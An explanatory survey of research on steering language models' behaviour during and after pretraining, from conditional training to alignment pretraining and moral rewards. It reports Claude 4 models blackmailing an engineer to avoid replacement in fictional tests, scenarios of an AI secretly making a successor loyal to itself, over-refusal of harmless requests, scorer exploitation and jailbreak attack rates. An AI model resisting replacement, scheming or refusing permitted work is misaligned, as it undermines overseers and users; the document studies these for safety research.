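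They also fine-tuned the models for language tasks from a benchmark called GLUE. A network with no pretraining averages 53.4 on these tasks.

| Pretraining method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
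| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training's 0.7-point loss on toxicity is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The very low result for reward-weighted regression may be partly due to batch size. In the toxicity experiments, both weighting methods used batches 16 times as large as those of the other methods, so their models received about a sixteenth as many updates from the same amount of text.

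Conditional training made the models' writing less varied, with a narrower range of words than ordinary models used. Filtering had the same effect to a lesser degree. The other three methods preserved the range of words but led to slightly more repetition within a passage. None of the models produced the same text every time.

The researchers then had another model, InstructGPT, write prompts designed to provoke bad output, building on the most effective ones over ten rounds. The most effective prompt drew an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the conditionally trained model and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. When the prompts sought personal information, they were much less effective on average against the conditionally trained model than against the ordinary one, but the most effective prompt drew 0.058 items per character from the conditionally trained model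 and 0.036 from the ordinary one. The attacks were still improving after ten rounds.

### Pretraining compared with fine-tuning

To test whether starting early matters, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and fine-tuned them with each of the five methods. The models saw a further 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens respectively, for a total of about 3.3 billion. On personal information, using conditional training throughout gave a misalignment score of 0.0013, while the lowest score from fine-tuning was 0.0018 with 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 with 330 million. Training with preferences throughout also did clearly better on toxicity, and it made models more resistant to attack. On personal information, these models took ten rounds of adversarial prompts to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

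This is the main evidence for starting early, but it has an important weakness. The models that used preferences throughout had scores for all 3.32 billion tokens, while the fine-tuned models had scores for only half or a tenth as many. We would expect this result if early training is special, but also if more feedback is simply better. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour depends closely on how much feedback it receives. A cleaner test would give two models the same number of scored tokens, one model early in training and the other late.

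The shorter fine-tuning run had another disadvantage when it used conditional training. The "good" and "bad" markers were new to the model, and introducing them worsened its behaviour and abilities for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the run. But developers normally fine-tune on far less than 10% of the training budget, so in that respect the comparison favoured fine-tuning.

The published comparison also left out reinforcement learning, the usual way of training chatbots on preferences. Korbak and colleagues tried it, but excluded it because its results were not competitive with their other fine-tuning. They don't expect pretraining with preferences to replace reinforcement learning. They say their method would probably need more feedback to produce an assistant like ChatGPT, but could reduce how much reinforcement learning is needed afterwards.

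### Changing the loss or changing the text

Conditional training performed best of the five methods, and it leaves the loss function unchanged because it is ordinary next-token prediction on text with labels added. Filtering is ordinary prediction on less text, and a developer could imitate reward-weighted regression by including good passages more often than bad ones. Only unlikelihood and advantage-weighted regression need a new term in the loss, and neither did well across all three criteria. There is therefore little difference between changing the objective and changing the data. Korbak and colleagues' results support labelling text at least as strongly as they support using a new loss.

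Labelling also takes fairly little compute. The scorer can be much smaller than the model being trained, and developers can reuse the labels every time they train on the same corpus.

The drawback is that the model still learns to write the bad text. When Korbak and colleagues started passages with the "bad" marker, their models tended to produce toxic language. They agreed with a reader's suggestion that developers could delete the marker before releasing a model. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of control too weak, especially for models that anyone can download, because an attacker may be able to work out and manipulate the signals.

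Their alternative does change the loss. The simplest version sets the loss to zero on every token in a toxic sentence but keeps the sentence in the text. If the sentence is an insult, the model is never trained to write it, but it is still trained to predict the harmless reply that follows, which requires making sense of the insult. A second version applies an unlikelihood penalty to the toxic sentence's tokens instead.

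They tested this by continuing the pretraining of OLMo, a one-billion-parameter model, for about four billion tokens. About 5% of the text came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Ordinary training on this mixture produced significantly more toxic output than either version of their method. Both versions also made it easier for a probe to tell toxic comments from civil ones using the model's activations. The unlikelihood version did worse on harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the zero-loss version and 17.41 for ordinary training.

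### Small models and simple scorers

Korbak and colleagues used a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When a reader asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, they said they weren't sure, but they thought the steady improvement with more data was weak evidence that larger models would benefit too. Later researchers have tried labelled and rewritten text on a larger scale, mostly to improve the data.

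A program could also score all three criteria, but the scores were crude proxies. The personal-information detector counts names of people, places and organisations, so an ordinary news report about a minister's visit to Paris could score badly. PEP8 covers the layout of code, not whether it works. None of the scorers could measure whether advice was kind or a story was good.

Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers for training and evaluation. A low toxicity score therefore shows that a model avoids text that Detoxify flags as toxic, but the model may still produce insults that Detoxify misses. Conditional training would even teach the model to produce them, because some would be marked "good" in the training data. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling their training text with one toxicity classifier and testing the models with another, Perspective. Their result suggests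 that training on one toxicity score can reduce toxicity as measured by another, although the two classifiers serve similar purposes and may miss some of the same toxic text.

### Whether earlier is always better

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. Their interventions were rewritten versions of harmful text, examples of refusals and, in some runs, labels. They introduced these at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and compared the resulting models with one trained only on safe text.

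With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest base models, and training only on safe text produced the least safe. Starting at the beginning was best when the developers used the labels to discard continuations that seemed likely to lead to the "harmful" label. Starting at the beginning also gave the highest average on general tests, 37.2% compared with 35.6% for starting at 60%.

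These results count against the idea that preferences must be present from the first token. They don't refute the Fresh Start Hypothesis, because the models trained only on safe text before the interventions began, so they had no bad habits to unlearn.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a more direct challenge in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried to make the models less toxic and scored their continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The treatments included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which adjusts the model's activations as it generates text.

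| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean pretraining | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

The models that had learned to produce toxic text were worse at first but ended up better. Li and colleagues attribute this to a model representing toxicity more distinctly when it has seen plenty of toxic text, so that later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' view that deleting bad text throws away something useful, but conflicts with their view that learning to produce such text makes a model harder to correct.

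Li and colleagues also tested two close relatives of conditional training that label each passage with its toxicity. These scored 22.02 and 18.99 on the same prompts, better than DPO after training on 4chan text. On a different set of prompts they scored 28.32 and 30.09, much worse than DPO's 13.02. Neither approach is clearly ahead, and all of this evidence concerns toxicity.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

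Korbak and colleagues trained their models only on existing text, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output. They consider reinforcement learning riskier, because a model trained to maximise a score is more likely to exploit the scorer's mistakes. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups nevertheless moved reinforcement learning into pretraining, most of them to improve reasoning.

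*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has a model reason before each prediction and rewards it when it gets the next token right. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that this uses too many resources and needs a starting model that can already reason. *RLP* (2025) instead rewards a chain of reasoning for how much it helps to predict the text that follows. If the reasoning raised the probability of the actual next token from 0.25 to 0.50, the gain would be 0.69 nats. Using this method in the last phase of pretraining raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight mathematics and science tests by 19%. Both methods still aim at better prediction, so neither trains a model to favour kind text over cruel text.

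In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a one-billion-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. After four billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs at such early points failed to improve. The model's general abilities hardly changed, whereas fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports less benefit from an early start in chess, where reinforcement learning achieved little with weakly pretrained models. A reward can only reinforce good answers that a model sometimes produces, so how early reinforcement learning can begin probably depends on how hard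 the task is. Bansal and colleagues also found smaller gains on harder mathematics until they added more mathematical text to pretraining.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Korbak and colleagues' original aim. Its method cuts the training text into chunks of 128 tokens and has the model write its own versions of the next chunk. A stronger, fully trained model judges these versions for quality, safety or factual accuracy, sometimes along with the original chunk and a rewrite of it. Training then favours the version rated highest.

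In their main experiments, Tan and colleagues applied this to an already pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters. Training for safety raised its average on safety tests from 76.9 to 91.1, and training for accuracy raised its average on factual tests from 42.3 to 57.6. Neither kind of training produced the other's benefit. For quality and accuracy, the same model judged both the training text and the results, a weakness shared by Korbak and colleagues' experiment. For safety, different models judged the two.

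The safety score can also be misleading. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on its own output without a judge, the model collapsed into producing meaningless strings of words and symbols, but its safety score was 99.5.

These experiments began with a finished base model, so they can't show whether it is better to keep a model from learning a bad habit than to correct it later. To test this, Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch. They measured each model's writing quality by how often the judge preferred its text to that of the original 1.4-billion-parameter model.

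| Text used for training | Preferred for quality (%) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3 | 85.2 |
| Rewritten text | 1.6 | 96.7 |
| Judge's choice of original or rewritten text | 5.3 | 96.4 |
| Judge's choice of rewritten text or the model's own | 32.4 | 97.5 |

All four runs used ordinary cross-entropy loss and differed only in the choice of text. The judge and the model's own writing made a large difference to quality but added little to safety, where training on rewritten text alone gave 11.5 of the 12.3 points of improvement.

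## The case for keeping the loss and changing the training text

Developers can change a base model's behaviour by changing the text it learns to predict. If they rewrote half of the cruel passages in the 60/40 example as kind ones, the best predictor's probability of cruelty would fall from 60% to 30%, and its prediction loss would fall from 0.67 to 0.61 nats.

Conditional training only labels text that already exists. Researchers who favour changing the text want to add what the web lacks, such as explanations of why something is harmful or examples of an AI refusing to do it. They also doubt that later training removes what a model has already learned. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write that "alignment is not unlearning". They compare pretraining to a child's education, in which adults carefully introduce and explain subjects like war and racism.

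### Rewriting the harmful part of the web

Maini and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages. They first had two classifiers score each page for safety, from 0 (safe) to 5, and used the higher score, which meant more false alarms but fewer missed unsafe pages.

A language model then took the pages that scored 1 to 3 and rewrote them in twelve styles, including podcasts and classroom lectures. One original page was a gallery entry for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynching was and how it is connected to racism. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

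The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They also turned these dialogues into articles about the moral issue, and they call these articles moral education.

Finally, they inserted a special marker, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at a random 5% or so of positions in harmful text. A method called SafeBeam uses this marker to steer the finished model. It tracks several possible continuations as the model writes. At each step, it checks how likely the marker is to come next in each continuation, discards the half where the marker is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

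The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complied with. It was 44% for an ordinary base model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals then brought both rates close to zero. The difference returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models again on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning (%) |
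|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8 |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8 |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0 |
| The same, with harmfulness markers | about 8 |

Removing all the harmful pages made the model less safe than leaving them in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education lowered it by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain. Because they added each kind of text on top of the previous ones, the experiment can't show what moral education would achieve alone.

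The timing of the markers made a large difference. When the researchers introduced them only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after mathematics training was about 30%.

General abilities held up well, and Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests. But Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, that the released model refused 33% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. When they gave its base model their own post-training, these refusals fell to 17% but attacks succeeded more often. Some of the released model's safety therefore came from a general readiness to refuse.

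### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text about AI that models were trained on. Science fiction and safety research both often describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that is told it is an AI assistant may predict that it will behave the same way. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system.

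The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a shorter final stage of pretraining that uses higher-quality text. The first model trained on unaltered text. For the second, a blocklist removed material about AI, which was 9.3% of the main corpus. The other two trained on the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

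To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI that wants to gain power or avoid being shut down. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

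For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included research papers, news stories and film plots, and they explained why the AI rejected the other option. The 1,503 questions based on textbooks had no matching documents.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions (%) | Misaligned choices, textbook questions (%) |
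|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

The training documents were based on the same scenarios as the article questions, so results on those questions are weak evidence that the lesson generalised. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence, although those questions have the same format and cover similar risks.

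This 1% of the text could have such an effect because what matters is how often each behaviour appears in the relevant context. Suppose the original text contains 1,000 passages in which an AI faces a choice like this, and it behaves badly in 450 of them. Adding 4,000 passages in which it behaves well would cut the share of bad behaviour from 45% to 9%. Filtering removes bad examples without adding good ones, which may be why it helped less.

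Random guessing would select the misaligned option 50% of the time, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for the aligned one. Adding bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on one set of questions and had no effect on the other. The evidence that good examples help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. The improvement from filtering is better support for self-fulfilling misalignment, but the blocklist also removed a lot of neutral text about AI.

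All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The safety data in post-training was mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests rather than deception or seeking power, so post-training aimed at those last two risks might have narrowed the gap.

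The theory does not easily explain why, after post-training, the model that had read extra examples of bad behaviour was better aligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour made such behaviour easier to correct in post-training, as in the earlier experiment with 4chan text. If so, the good examples may help partly because of the subject they cover, and not only because of the behaviour they show.

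Adding good examples throughout training lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45%. Scores fell by 11 points on both an easy science test and a test of everyday physical reasoning. Each model was trained only once, so some of these drops could be due to chance.

The type of document mattered too. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well. They suggest that too many of a story's tokens go to plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't apply the story's lessons to high-stakes situations.

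### Why safe text may not be enough

A model can combine harmless facts into harmful advice. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a small model trained on an invented world of drugs and their effects. The training text might include the fact that drug B causes heart failure, which is a useful warning. Only the reverse, naming a drug when asked for one that causes heart failure, counted as harmful.

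Even after every harmful statement was deleted from the training text, the model could name drugs that cause dangerous effects, because it had learned from harmless examples how to go from an effect to a drug. The researchers tested this by giving the model the start of an answer to continue, and by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

| Training text | Harmful answers when given a start (%) | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning (%) |
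|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements deleted | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| All mentions of dangerous effects deleted | near 0 | near 0 |
| Harmful statements deleted, safety reflections added | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Deleting all mentions of dangerous effects worked, but it cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. With safety reflections, accuracy was 75%.

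A safety reflection is a short verdict on the text just before it. Li, Tang and colleagues split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each one as safe or unsafe and identifies the type of harm. The text ends after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. Post-training conversations have the same format. Maini and colleagues' markers appear at random points in harmful text, sometimes before the harmful part, and need SafeBeam to work well. Reflections work with ordinary sampling because the model writes them as it generates text.

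The researchers then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text with reflections, and compared it with a model that had reflections only in post-training. The first model recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the second, but raised slightly more false alarms. The first model had also seen far more reflections, so its advantage could come from the amount of training as well as its timing. The gap narrowed in larger models.

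Safety reflections protected the model well against fine-tuning on harmful examples, but only when its developer could add to the fine-tuning data and set the prompt. In the main test, the developer added 30 of its own examples and prompted the model to begin each answer with a reflection, and the attack success rate was 7%. Without these two measures it was 79.5%, and even harmless fine-tuning raised it from zero to about 21%. Safety reflections therefore offer little protection for models that anyone can download and retrain.

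### When the text should change

The best time to introduce such text seems to depend partly on how the finished model generates its answers. Using Maini and colleagues' data, Sam and colleagues got the safest base models under ordinary sampling by introducing the text 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With SafeBeam decoding, introducing it from the start was best.

Ordinary sampling uses only the probability of each continuation, while SafeBeam also uses the probability of the marker after it. Suppose a harmful continuation has a probability of 0.6 and a harmless one 0.4. Ordinary sampling will produce the harmful one 60% of the time, whether or not the model can classify it as harmful. If the marker has a probability of 0.20 after the harmful continuation and 0.01 after the harmless one, SafeBeam discards the harmful one even though it is more probable. If the marker is equally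 likely after both, SafeBeam can't distinguish them.

SafeBeam therefore needs a reliable link between the marker and harmful text, and a model trained with the marker from the beginning has longer to learn that link. Sam and colleagues' probes support this explanation, because the probes separated safe from harmful text most accurately in such models.

The reason the best starting point is later with ordinary sampling is less clear. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a good grasp of language before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety, but they didn't test this. Models that started later also saw less of the safety text, but the amount can't be the whole explanation, because more of it didn't consistently make models safer.

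The pattern varied between tests. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% was best with ordinary sampling. Another test used an automated search for strings of characters that would make each model comply with harmful requests. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted this attack better than the one that started at 0%, but with ordinary sampling the starting point made little difference.

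Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. They tried adding them only during midtraining, roughly the last 10% of training, or only in a further stage that made up the last 1%. Among models trained without other text about AI, the rate of misaligned choices on article questions was 4.2% with examples throughout, 2.3% with examples only in midtraining and 2.8% with examples only in the last 1%. Among models that had kept the other text about AI, using examples throughout gave the lower rate after post-training, at 13.2% compared with 15.2% for the last 1%. The late versions used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, and developers can add the examples to an existing model without repeating its pretraining.

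Minder and colleagues make the strongest case for starting early. They wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted, and had a language model use it to write short first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents. The comments made up 0.55% of the tokens. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only at the end. This avoids a weakness in Korbak and colleagues' comparison, in which the models that started early also received more feedback.

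The main experiment trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of text. On moral dilemmas unlike those in the comments, the model trained with comments throughout chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model trained with them at the end, which did no better than a model trained without comments. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage of starting early was only about 4 points. Starting late was at least as good for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

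These findings may be compatible. Tice and colleagues' questions closely resemble their documents, and late training seems to be enough for behaviour that a model has read about directly. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required the model to apply values to new situations. Starting early helped with this, but only when post-training used answers in the same style as the comments. Both groups measured choices between fixed options, which may not predict what a model does when its options are not fixed.

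### Whether post-training is shallow

Much of the case for changing the pretraining text rests on the claim that post-training is shallow, so a model easily returns to habits from pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* is often cited for this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes it as showing that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining lasts much better. Maini and colleagues' mathematics test also supports this claim, since ordinary models lost much of their safety after training on harmless problems.

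*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) offers a similar explanation for a failure in Anthropic's models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. Most of their safety training consisted of conversations without examples of using tools to act independently. The researchers think the models fell back on what they learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related test, a model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

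They then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters behaving well. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Stories worked better here than in Tice and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the models were more capable or because the stories explained the characters' reasons.

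But Kutasov and colleagues also found that post-training can have broad effects if the examples are good. Training on thousands of conversations in which the model resisted temptations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well, even though these conversations were quite unlike the tests. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations led to improvements that extended to other subjects and held up under adversarial pressure. The shallowness that Maini and colleagues observed may therefore come from training on a narrow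 set of refusals rather than from training late.

Changes made during pretraining can also fade with further training. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Success rates for harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the models that had seen the comments from the start had no clear protection. Those models kept their lead on moral dilemmas, although their scores fell. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples restored most of what was lost.

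OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. After pretraining, researchers added 340 million tokens of documents about either good or bad AI, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. The documents about good AI still led to better answers on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations and tasks, there was no consistent difference between the two versions. In conversations, both usually did as well as or better than a model trained without the documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about the subject may have helped, which would also explain the awkward result in Tice and colleagues' study. The experiment used no safety training, so it doesn't show how the documents would interact with it.

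In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training contradicts the documents. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about an invented trading world in which AI clerks assign crews according to a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

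The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the lowest price over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. Even with no contradictory examples, the documents were a weak substitute for demonstrations. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only some of the charter's rules, the model followed the other rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. Most of these results come from a single training run.

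Documents seem to influence a model most when later training leaves a question open. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. A few clear examples in post-training can outweigh very many documents, so it is misleading to say that models simply revert to what they learned in pretraining. However, Baines and colleagues added their documents after most of pretraining, and values learned from the start might be harder to override. Minder and colleagues' chemistry test gives some support for this for moral choices, but not for refusing harmful requests.

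## The case for adding a moral reward after pretraining

In Baines and colleagues' trading world, 164 examples used in later training had more effect than 190 million tokens of documents. If later training is that powerful, developers could leave the pretraining text unchanged and teach good behaviour afterwards. On this view, a model should first learn about the world as it is, including its cruelty, and then receive rewards for acting well.

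Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) give one version of the argument in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They treat a pretrained model as a common-sense model of the world that already has some idea of how a situation will unfold, so reinforcement learning can begin from sensible behaviour instead of random trial and error. Because the model also understands language, they hope that a reward in one setting will teach it a principle it can apply in others.

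### The objective and its solution

The usual objective balances the reward against the distance the model moves from its starting point:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The expected reward is the average score of the new model's own answers. The constant β sets how strongly the KL penalty discourages moving away from the starting model. This penalty is meant to preserve what the model learned in pretraining, such as how to write coherently.

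For each prompt, one distribution of answers gives the highest possible value. If p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of an answer y, and r(y) is its reward, the best new probability is

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out the proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

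β ln Z − β × KL(new model ‖ p*)

Training can't change Z, which depends only on the starting model and the reward. At best, it reduces the remaining divergence to zero, which happens only when the new model equals p*.

In the 60/40 example, suppose the kind continuation has a reward of 1 and the cruel one 0. With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the kind continuation's probability of 0.40 by exp(2), or 7.39, giving 2.96. The cruel one stays at 0.60. Dividing each by the total of 3.56 gives a probability of 0.83 for the kind continuation and 0.17 for the cruel one.

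| β | Probability of the cruel continuation | KL divergence from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.92 |

Removing cruelty altogether produces a KL divergence of only 0.92 nats here, whereas it made the loss infinite when developers added a penalty to the prediction loss. The KL divergence stays finite because it averages over what the new model writes rather than what people wrote. A model can therefore drop a common behaviour with a limited increase in KL divergence, but it can't easily gain a very rare one, because the formula multiplies the old probability. With β = 0.5 and a reward of 1, an answer that the starting model gives once in a million attempts rises to about seven in a million, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

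*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets reward training with a KL penalty as updating a belief. The starting model is the prior belief, the reward is evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief. This fits the case for adding the reward late, since the model gets its knowledge of the world from the prior and its standard of good behaviour from the evidence.

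The mathematics doesn't depend on the kind of reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same solution holds for human preferences and for checks on whether an answer is correct. It would also hold for a score for kindness or literary style. The paper also connects this objective to reward-weighted fine-tuning, which includes Korbak and colleagues' reward-weighted regression. Both methods have the same ideal result, but reinforcement learning can also correct mistakes that appear only in the model's own output.

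Real training only approximates the solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit KL penalty often differs little from stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. With the penalty, models earned more of the measured reward at a given distance, but they did no better on the quality the reward was meant to measure.

### An early moral judge in text games

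The idea of a separate moral judge predates today's chatbots. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a test from 25 text adventure games by the 1980s company Infocom. Annotators spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' code and marking morally significant actions with a severity from 1 to 3. When experts played the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so an agent trained only on points would learn to act immorally at times.

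The agent used GPT-2 to suggest actions and a second network to estimate the points each would earn. The researchers added a classifier trained on everyday moral judgements. Whenever it rated an action as immoral, they subtracted 10 from the action's estimated value, which in effect banned it. The average immorality score fell by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, while the agent's progress through the games hardly changed, going from 3.68% to 3.64%.

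Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for immoral actions worked less well, with an immorality score of 2.15. The classifier's mistakes caused much of the problem for both methods. When the researchers replaced the classifier with their own annotations, immorality fell to 0.13 with the ban and 1.26 with the reward penalty. But Hendrycks and colleagues see one basic advantage in a reward, since it can take an action's consequences into account.

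### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant and colleagues applied moral rewards to the language model itself, using the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The table lists the model's points first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Yet both players earn more when both cooperate than when both defect.

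Tennant and colleagues used a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Its prompt included the points table and the previous moves, but they labelled the actions "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't rely on what it had read about the game. The main opponent played tit for tat, copying the other player's last move. They compared four rewards, including a deontological one, which enforces a duty, and a utilitarian one, which measures the total benefit to everyone.

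| Reward | Value in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | The model's points |
| Deontological | −3 if the model defects after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | The model's points plus the opponent's points |
| Selfish and deontological | The model's points, minus 3 if it defects after the opponent cooperated |

An invalid answer scored −6 under all four rewards. The prompt always asked which action would earn the most points, so the two purely moral rewards trained the model to put something else ahead of the literal request.

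The selfish reward taught the model to defect. With the deontological reward, it almost completely stopped defecting against opponents who had just cooperated, and with the utilitarian reward it learned to cooperate. With the combined reward, it cooperated about half the time but avoided defecting against opponents who had just cooperated, which makes sense because the penalty of 3 for doing so is larger than the one point gained. A model trained on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for 500 partly unlearned its selfish strategy. In later tests it played much like the models trained on moral rewards alone.

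The deontological reward also made the model cooperate more after the opponent had defected, although both actions then scored zero. The ideal solution treats each prompt separately and leaves probabilities unchanged where the rewards are equal. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a reward in one situation can change its behaviour in another. Supporters of moral rewards depend on this effect, but they can't use the formula for the ideal solution to predict which learned behaviour will carry over.

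Tennant and colleagues tested this with four other games, new names for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator, but it now usually defected against a defector. The utilitarian model cooperated in nearly every situation, even in a game where the highest total required defection. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma always adds two points to the total, so the model could earn the full reward without considering anyone's welfare, and it seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total.

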